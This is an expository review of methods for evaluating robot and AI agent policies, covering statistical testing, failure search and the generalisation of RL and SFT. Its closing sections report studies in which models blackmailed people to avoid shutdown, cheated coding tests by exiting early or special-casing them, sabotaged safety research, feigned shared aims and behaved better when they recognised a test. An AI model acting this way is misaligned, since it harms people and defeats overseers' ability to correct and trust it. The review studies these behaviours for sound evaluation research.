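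Partial scores speed this up because they use rounds that a success-or-failure test would ignore. Suppose both policies fail, but the new one completes 90% of the task and the old one never moves. A test that counts only successes records a tie, while N-SCORE multiplies the points by 1.45. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, Snyder and colleagues found that N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that count only successes. Close comparisons still take many trials. The evaluator also has to choose partial scores in advance that reflect what matters, since a drone that crashes at the last gate has completed most of the course but may be destroyed.

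### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials are cheap but may be biased, and real trials are accurate but scarce. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them by using a few real trials to correct the average of many simulated ones. The evaluator draws a large number of scenarios at random, simulates all of them, and repeats a random selection on the real robot. Then

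estimated success rate = simulated success rate in all scenarios + average of (real result − simulated result) in the repeated scenarios.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and the evaluator repeats 40 of them with a real robot. In those 40, the simulated robot succeeded 34 times (85%) and the real one 28 times (70%). The simulator overstated success by 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80% minus 15 points, or 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials alone because the 40 scenarios happened to be slightly easier than average.

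How much this helps depends on how often the simulated and real robots get the same result in the same scenario. If the real robot failed in six scenarios where the simulated one succeeded, and their results matched in the other 34, the standard error of the estimate would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 7 for the real trials alone. But the same totals, 34 successes in simulation and 28 in reality, could also arise if the results differed in 18 scenarios, with only the simulated robot succeeding in 12 and only the real one in six. The standard error would then be about 10 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the real trials alone.

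Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms with policies trained by imitation, but it does not depend on how a policy was trained. It needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials for equally precise results. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a different paper from the one by Snyder and colleagues with the same main title, applies the same correction to fine-grained manipulation tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

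The resulting confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, though it will be wider. But it covers only the average over the scenarios the evaluator sampled from, and the method is little help with rare failures. If the simulated and real results agreed in all 40 repeated scenarios, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 7% of the rest, and a million more simulated trials wouldn't reduce that figure. An evaluator worried about one-in-1,000 failures therefore has to search for them deliberately.

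## How do evaluators search for the conditions in which behaviour breaks?

A well-trained agent passes nearly every test that an evaluator draws at random, so random tests reveal little about how it fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used about 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stay standing. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would take 77 hours, on average, to find one fall, and a tester who ran as many episodes as were used in training would still have a 7% chance of finding none. The team also tested 50 versions of the agent saved during training, and 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36 against each other.

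Walking robots present the same difficulty. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, started from a Go2 policy that failed 3.58 times per 10,000 simulated runs. As such a policy improves, evaluators need more runs to find its next failure.

Evaluators choose test conditions deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. The main methods need only a simulator in which the evaluator can set the conditions and observe the result, without access to the agent's internal workings.

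| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What the search optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A written requirement and a range for each condition | The margin by which the agent meets the requirement, made as small as possible | A scenario that breaks the requirement |
| Adaptive stress testing | A definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance | The probability of a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure | The likeliest path to failure that the search found |
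| Importance sampling | How often each condition occurs in reality | The mix of test conditions, to make the estimate precise | A failure rate |

### Falsifying a written requirement

Suppose a drone must stay at least 0.5 m from every obstacle. Its *robustness score* for a flight is

robustness = smallest distance to any obstacle − 0.5 m.

If the closest the drone comes to an obstacle is 0.8 m, it scores 0.3. A negative score means that it broke the requirement.

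The score is useful even when the drone passes. Suppose it scores 0.3 in a 4 m/s wind, 0.2 in a 5 m/s wind, and 0.1 in a 5 m/s wind with a heavy parcel. A pass-or-fail test would record three identical passes, but the falling scores give evaluators a reason to try more wind and more weight. At 6 m/s with the parcel, the drone comes within 0.4 m of a wall and scores −0.1, which is a failure. Real searches vary many conditions at once, using optimisation, trajectory planning or reinforcement learning, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

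A search that only follows falling scores can get stuck where every small change makes the score rise, even if a very different scenario would cause a crash. One remedy is to begin at the extremes of each range and work inwards. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tried this on a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives away forwards. (Language-model agents had tuned the controller over repeated simulated trials, so it did not learn by reinforcement learning.)

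The team varied the weather, the time the car had to settle before starting, two of the controller's switching points, and two settings that should have made no difference, which gave 1,152 combinations. The search tested the corners of this grid first, then repeatedly halved the distance between passing and failing points, tested the middle, and traced the edge of each successful region. After 631 tests it had found 181 of the 195 combinations that worked. The other 14 lay in two sparse regions where every sampled point had failed. Successes were rare here, but the same search could just as easily miss a small pocket of failures in a mostly safe range.

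The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% in its original conditions but succeeded in 16.9% of the full grid. Much of the grid used switching points other than the tuned ones, and with half of the 12 combinations of switching points the controller never succeeded in any weather, so the 16.9% does not estimate how it would do on new roads.

The wording of the requirement also changed the result. Chandra Shekar and colleagues required the car to finish turning, and to stop sliding, before the controller handed back control. A looser score built into their test software also counted any turning after the handover. By that score, the best combination of switching points had 54.2% success, although the car never completed the turn in time with those settings.

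### Finding the likeliest failure

Falsification can return a failure that would almost never happen. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into a vehicle's path at the last moment, and no controller could avoid every such crash. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most probable failure. It trains a second learner to choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, while the agent under test stays the same.

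Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this second learner three kinds of reward:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- minus the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to a failure, if it ends without one
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, at every step before the end.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third part favours likely sequences. Suppose that in any second the air around a drone is calm with probability 0.9, gusty with probability 0.09 and violent with probability 0.01. In a five-second flight, the drone hits a wall after either one violent gust or three ordinary gusts in a row. The first path has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066, and the second 0.09³ × 0.9², or about 0.0006. Their logarithms are −5.0 and −7.4, so the learner gets more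 reward for finding the violent gust.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and found near collisions in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the other. The team started with encounters that were likely to go wrong, so the 18% rate is not an estimate of real-world risk.

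The same team also searched for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. They ran both systems in parallel and rewarded the learner for the difference between them. An evaluator could use this method to compare a retrained policy with the previous version, or a learned policy with a conventional controller.

Later work changed the search algorithm and the application. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, in simulated driving, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search used for aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

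### Recovering a failure rate

A search that deliberately looks for failures finds far more of them than ordinary use would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

weight = how often the condition occurs in reality ÷ how often it occurs in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed tests ÷ number of tests.

Suppose strong crosswinds affect 1% of a drone's flights, and the evaluator makes half of 1,000 simulated flights windy. Each windy flight gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each calm one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the drone crashes on 40 windy flights and no calm ones, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.08%. With the natural mix of weather, 1,000 flights would have included about ten windy ones, with a 45% chance of no crashes.

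However, a single crash in calm weather would have more than tripled the estimate, from 0.08% to 0.28%. If the evaluator had made 99% of the flights windy, that crash would have had a weight of 99. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by drawing some of the tests from the real mix of conditions. If 10% of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10.

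The evaluator also has to know which conditions are dangerous, which is hard when the agent almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often and in related ways. They then drew many starting positions at random and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a failure took about 33 episodes for the humanoid, 3,100 times fewer than with random testing, and about five for a simulated racing car, 198 times fewer.

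Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took about 15,000 episodes, far more than finding a first failure but far fewer than the 510,000 needed with random testing. The estimate took longer because it has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. The team selected scenarios in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. A scenario with a predicted risk of 1% had a one-in-ten chance of selection, and one with a risk of 0.01% had a one-in-100 chance, so the test still included conditions that looked safe. If the predictor underestimates the risk of a dangerous condition, the estimated failure rate will often be too low, because the few tests that would reveal the danger may never be run.

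In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test the safety of automated cars. They trained simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations more often. Chandra Shekar and colleagues say this cut the testing required by orders of magnitude.

Recent work has concentrated on making the estimates stable. The established cross-entropy method adjusts the mix of test conditions in rounds, moving towards increasingly rare near-failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first find the regions, then refine the mix under a constraint that keeps the estimate's variance finite. They caution that finite variance does not guarantee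 a stable answer from a fixed number of tests.

He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm picking up a banana. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was 12.44, so the trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rates of 3.72% for their method and 8.53% for a comparison policy are therefore very uncertain.

### From simulated failures to real ones

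A robot may fail in simulation but not in reality, or the reverse. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use many simulated runs to choose a few real tests. After each batch of real tests, their software updates its predictions of where the robot will fail. It also prioritises scenarios unlike those it has already tested.

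In one experiment, a real Go2 robot had to walk at commanded speeds, and each search method had 30 tests. About 60% of the new method's tests produced a failure, compared with 50% for a rival method. About 20% of the new method's tests produced a severe failure, compared with none of the rival's. The team ran each method only twice, so the difference in overall failure rates could easily be due to chance.

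In a separate test on detecting cars in images, the team removed both the preference for unfamiliar scenarios and a step that spread out each batch. The share of tests that found a failure rose from 24% to 32%, but a measure of the failures' variety fell from 0.78 to 0.48, and the share of severe failures fell from 3% to 1%. A search that finds many failures may therefore have found the same weakness many times.

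Conventional simulators also need someone to build every object and its physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the simulator with Veo, a video-generating model further trained on robot recordings. The evaluator edits a photograph of the robot's table, for example by adding a toy. Veo fills in the views from the robot's other cameras, then generates video of the predicted results of the policy's actions. People watch the video and score the attempt as a success or failure. The policies had learned from human demonstrations, but the method does not depend on how a policy was trained.

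The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks. To test new conditions, the team recreated the edited scenes with real objects, making four kinds of change: a coloured background cloth, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle.

Veo predicted that the toys would hurt the best policy's performance the least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The real trials largely agreed. To measure ranking errors, the team found, for each condition, the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition Veo had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four conditions, unrelated numbers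 would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

Veo also predicted how five versions of the policy would compare under each change. Its predictions were good for the background and the toys, but less useful for unfamiliar objects, because every version handled those badly. Predicted success rates were always lower than real ones, so Veo is better suited to ranking policies than to estimating how often one will succeed. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation than clumsiness.

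The team then searched for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes with hazards such as a sharp object or a person's hand. It kept only scenes in which working out the safe action required both the picture and the instruction. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed it with scissors still on the keyboard. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. These are selected examples, so they do not establish what share of the problems found in video would occur in reality.

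Veo was least reliable when the robot touched objects, particularly small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each episode also lasted only eight seconds, so the method could not find failures that take longer to develop.

### Turning failures into training terrain

Engineers can use the failures that a search finds to decide what an agent should practise next. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *FCTS* for a four-legged robot that climbs over obstacles.

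1. The software runs the current policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of test terrains and finds the point where it most often stops.
2. It records the cause of the failure, the tilt of the robot's body and a height map of the surrounding eight metres.
3. A language model uses this record to write three new terrains. One reproduces the failure, another varies its shape, and the third combines the two.
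4. The policy trains on the new terrains for half of its practice and on earlier ones for the other half, so that it does not lose old skills.

The software keeps the policy from every round and can return to an earlier one if a line of training stops helping. It ran several rounds in parallel and completed 25 in 24 hours.

The team scanned two real sites, kept them out of training, and tested the policies on simulated routes through them. The comparison methods used either hand-designed terrains or terrains written by a language model that received only overall scores.

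| Route | Failure-guided training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Debris site, easy | 84.0% | 31.5% |
| Debris site, medium | 85.8% | 28.4% |
| Debris site, hard | 44.7% | 14.9% |
| Debris site, very hard | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Exposed beams, medium | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| Exposed beams, hard | 27.7% | 23.8% |

The method did much better on the debris site, including three further routes that the team laid out directly, but its results on the beams were mixed. The most successful line of training used mostly rubble, ramps and raised blocks, which may have prepared the robot better for debris than for narrow beams. A Boston Dynamics Spot robot also crossed a real course with a pallet, a block and stairs, but this was a demonstration, not a measurement of its success rate.

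Parameswaran and colleagues chose among the saved policies by testing them on the scan of the target site. That is sensible for someone who has a scan and wants the best policy for that site. But because the policy was chosen by its test score, the score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

### What a search can miss

A search in a simulator cannot find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out. ANYmal's simulator did not model mud, for example, so no setting of it would have produced a fall in mud. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a collision caused by a pilot who ignored one.

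The simulator can also be wrong about things it does include. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, the car turned 179° and 171°, as they expected from the simulations. But the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, while its body rolled only about a tenth as much. Harder sideways acceleration should make a car roll more, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff. A search for rollovers in that simulator could have found none and given false reassurance.

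A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the aircraft in the 82 encounters without a near collision were safe or the search had missed something. The confidence bounds for random trials do not apply, because the tests in a search are not drawn at random. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system contains no failure, but it is difficult to apply to large, complex systems.

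Evaluators can check a search by running it on a controller with a known fault. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares faulty and repaired versions of a controller for a surgical robot. Random testing gave nearly the same overall failure rate for both. The faulty version did worse only in the region affected by the motors' limits, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have missed the fault.

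Failures also become less useful as tests once an agent has been retrained on them. An agent that is retrained on 40 failures and then passes all 40 may have learned only those cases. Uesato and colleagues looked for failures by repeating the starting positions from which their agents had failed in training. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of those positions but still fell from others. Evaluators should therefore keep some failures out of training and run a new search afterwards, preferably with a different method.

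The retrained agent also needs to be retested in ordinary conditions. On two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, He and colleagues found that policies retrained with extra practice on risky scenarios failed more often overall than the originals, at 2.13% against 1.87% on one set and 16.3% against 14.4% on the other. The team got lower failure rates than the originals only by keeping both policies and using the retrained one when the predicted risk was high.

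## Does the same happen in agents built on large pretrained models?

Most of the robot policies described so far started from random network values and learned everything in a simulator. Agents built on large pretrained models go through more stages of training. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict text, or text and images, from an enormous collection. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers or demonstrations. Reinforcement learning usually comes last and covers far fewer situations.

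A situation missing from the reinforcement-learning stage may therefore still be familiar to the agent. Suppose an agent practises only maths problems in that stage and then gets better at writing programs. Its pretraining data probably included a vast number of programs, so the maths practice may have taught it something useful for programming, or only made it better at using what it had already learned.

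### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two such models, π0 and π0.5, on demonstrations, then trained them further by reinforcement learning in simulation. These models start each movement from random noise and refine it in steps, which makes it hard to calculate how probable the movement was. The learning algorithm needs that probability, so the team added a known amount of randomness to the refinement, trying two methods called Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise.

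In one benchmark, a robot arm had to put one of 16 types of object on one of 17 receptacles in one of 16 scenes. The table gives success rates for π0.5 with Flow-SDE.

| Condition | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 40.1% | 90.9% |
| New backgrounds and textures | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| New objects, or extra objects as distractions | 16.6% | 34.5% |
| New starting positions and disturbances | 22.4% | 45.4% |

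Before reinforcement learning, new backgrounds made no difference to the average. Chen and colleagues credit pretraining for this kind of visual robustness. Reinforcement learning then improved the robot's results in every row, but most in the training conditions. The gap between the training conditions and the average of the other three rows grew from 14 to 42 percentage points.

With Flow-SDE, the relative gain was 127% in training conditions and 87% outside them. Chen and colleagues describe the gains as comparable, but they compare Flow-SDE's 127% with the 102% gain outside training from a different method, Flow-Noise.

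In a second benchmark, the robot had to complete five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar lighting, textures and layout. Reinforcement learning in three other scenes raised its success rate from 61.3% to 79.1%. Training in the test scene instead raised it to 87.0%, so training in the other scenes produced about 70% of that gain.

Chen and colleagues got different results when they changed the task. They trained the models on 45 manipulation tasks and tested them on five others. Success on the training tasks rose steadily, but success on the new ones fluctuated without significant improvement. They conclude that reinforcement learning refined the robot's movements but did not help it with new kinds of task, though it did not erase what the robot could already do. Five tasks are a small sample, and the team froze the part of the network that interprets images and instructions, which may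 have limited what the robot could learn about new tasks.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which a robot model performed much better with new objects, instructions and starting conditions after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning required far more training resources. Google DeepMind's tests in generated video showed that new objects also remain difficult for policies trained only on demonstrations.

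### Memorising and generalising

The same comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning has been central to research on language models. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, a model combined four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model followed directions through a city, using compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

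The team took a model that had already been through some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
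| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the card suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words count correct steps, not completed routes. After more SFT, the model probably kept giving compass directions even though the new rule allowed only relative ones, which would explain the fall to 1.3%.

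Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but the gains with new card values were only three or four points. The largest gain, in new cities, may be based on very few routes, since the percentages are consistent with a test of 18 routes. Reinforcement learning failed when the starting model had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because its rambling answers could not earn rewards. It also failed when the model had too much SFT, because the model kept applying the old rule.

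Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later disputed the general conclusion in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointing out that the two methods usually receive different amounts of data. In their experiment, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each maths problem, while SFT used one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well on reasoning tasks outside maths, and it did better with a mixture of data from two models.

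This result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model the team had already trained with it. SFT was partly transferring what that model had learned.

The length of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its results outside maths improved little or got worse. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. Weaker models gained less, and low-quality solutions did harm. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also suggests that poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning may come from unfavourable training conditions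 rather than the method itself.

### From maths to other subjects

Many language models now train by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, usually maths problems. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, this training raised a model's average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on 12 reasoning tasks outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8.

The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because three of the 12 tasks account for about four fifths of it. On one of these, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Guessing would have scored about 10, so the original model was probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring software could not read. Part of the gain therefore probably came from learning to state answers clearly, which is useful but different from learning to reason about new subjects.

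Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Where and What to Reward?* that reasoning itself can improve. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 maths problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. On a maths test, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while badly formatted answers were already rare before training.

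They also trained the same model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. This version did almost as well as the one trained on maths, both on the maths test (79.2% against 79.8%) and on the programming test (82.3% against 82.9%). Two such different kinds of training had nearly the same effect on these tests, so much of the gain probably comes from drawing out abilities the model already had.

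Training on maths also improved the model's conversation, but less than training on chat did. When another AI model judged their answers against a reference model's, the original model won 4.3% of the time, the maths-trained version 29.9% and the chat-trained version 61.2%. A reward that checks only the final answer provides little incentive to improve the rest of the response.

The training subject also affects how far the gains spread. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one of six subjects at a time. Training on tables improved its accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on maths improved it by 5.0. Maths was among the subjects that helped the others least.

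Skills for using a computer may also transfer between settings. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), reinforcement learning on terminal data raised a model's score for predicting how a computer terminal would respond to commands by 14.2 points. Its prediction scores in three other settings, including web search and software engineering, rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other settings appeared within ten training steps, so the model may instead have learned a better way to present its predictions.

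### What pretraining has to supply

None of these studies could control the model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did so in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own small models on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem had a set number of operations and a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

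In one experiment, models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations set in one type of story. For a second type, pretraining included only two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data these problems made up. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of every length in both types. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skill to the second type when it had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but when it had made up 1%, the models improved even on its 20-operation problems.

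This is probably because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. A little early exposure produces occasional successes, which reinforcement learning can then make more common. These models had only 100 million parameters, so the 1% threshold may not apply to larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could help a model solve harder problems than those in its pretraining. They measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On problems of two to ten operations, which pretraining had covered well, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. The models became more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. When the researchers instead trained them on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 also rose on problems of 15 to 20 operations.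 They argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

### Good conduct in conversation and in action

Developers also train models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests. Until recently, much of this training took place in conversation. Good behavior in conversation does not always carry over when the model works as an agent with access to email or files, where it can do harm directly.

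In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour was conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. They cited as evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

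They then tried several kinds of further training and measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

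The last kind of training worked best and used the least data, even though it did not put the AI itself in a dilemma or give it any tools. Conduct learned in conversation can therefore carry over to agentic tasks, but the content of the conversations matters. When the researchers rebuilt the advice data without a final step that rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

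Adding tools to the training conversations also helped the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed to use them.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tool-using agents kept most of the effect of safety training after further training to be more helpful, but across all the training methods, safer agents were less helpful. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which an agent wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests and training designed for chat models are unlikely to generalise to agents.

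Training on a harmless subject can also make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found this in models trained on maths, which sometimes complied after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the solutions used for training left out the long reasoning, which suggests that the models had learned to work around obstacles of any kind.

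### When cheating spreads

In the most worrying cases, a model learns to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, after teaching them about the exploits. The models learned to cheat, and outside those tasks they also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

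In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with a publicly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The instructions hinted at both methods. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

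The researchers then measured misconduct unrelated to coding. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also tested a wide range of other scenarios. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to cheat.

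Fixing the faulty tests prevented both the cheating and the wider misconduct. A second remedy, *inoculation prompting*, was to leave the tests unchanged but tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this the most reliable of the remedies they tried. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the wording of the prompt.

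Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described cheating more favourably and maintained this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five models that were not. A model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to how it would generalise from later training.

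This is not goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was faulty, but the harm spread well beyond the tasks that contained the fault.

### What evaluators have to do differently

A coverage audit needs the full training record, which evaluators rarely have for a pretrained model. Developers seldom publish the pretraining data, and it would be hard to search thoroughly even if they did. A rough description of the data would not be enough, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the difference between 0.1% and 1% of the data decided whether an ability could develop. Evaluators can still use the log of the reinforcement-learning stage, but only to establish that a situation was new to that stage.

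To find out which stage produced an ability, evaluators can test *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. They run the same tests on the checkpoints from after pretraining, after SFT and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts at each task. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards. Its pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, was already 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%, so reinforcement learning made an existing ability more reliable. If the model had failed all 128 attempts before reinforcement learning, the ability might be new, although a true success rate of up to about 2% would still be plausible.

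The comparison can mislead in two ways. An early checkpoint may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the required format, like the model that scored below chance on a multiple-choice test. Evaluators should therefore show it the format and read a sample of its failures. Ren and colleagues also found that performance can fall before it rises, so comparing only two checkpoints may suggest the wrong trend. Kutasov and colleagues tracked four differently prepared models throughout reinforcement learning and found that the benefits of the models' earlier training lasted. Outside evaluators can track models this way only if the developer gives them the checkpoints.

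A pretrained model may also recognise a test, either because it read about the test in pretraining or because the scenario looks contrived. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the first problem by using models whose pretraining ended before anyone had published the blackmail scenario. The second is harder to avoid. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests, the measured rate will be 2.8%, less than a third of the rate in real use.

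Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning and compare how it behaves in runs with and without them. A lack of such remarks proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Making scenarios more realistic also helps, as does varying details that should not matter. Changing the AI's name in Anthropic's tests showed how much such a detail can affect the result.

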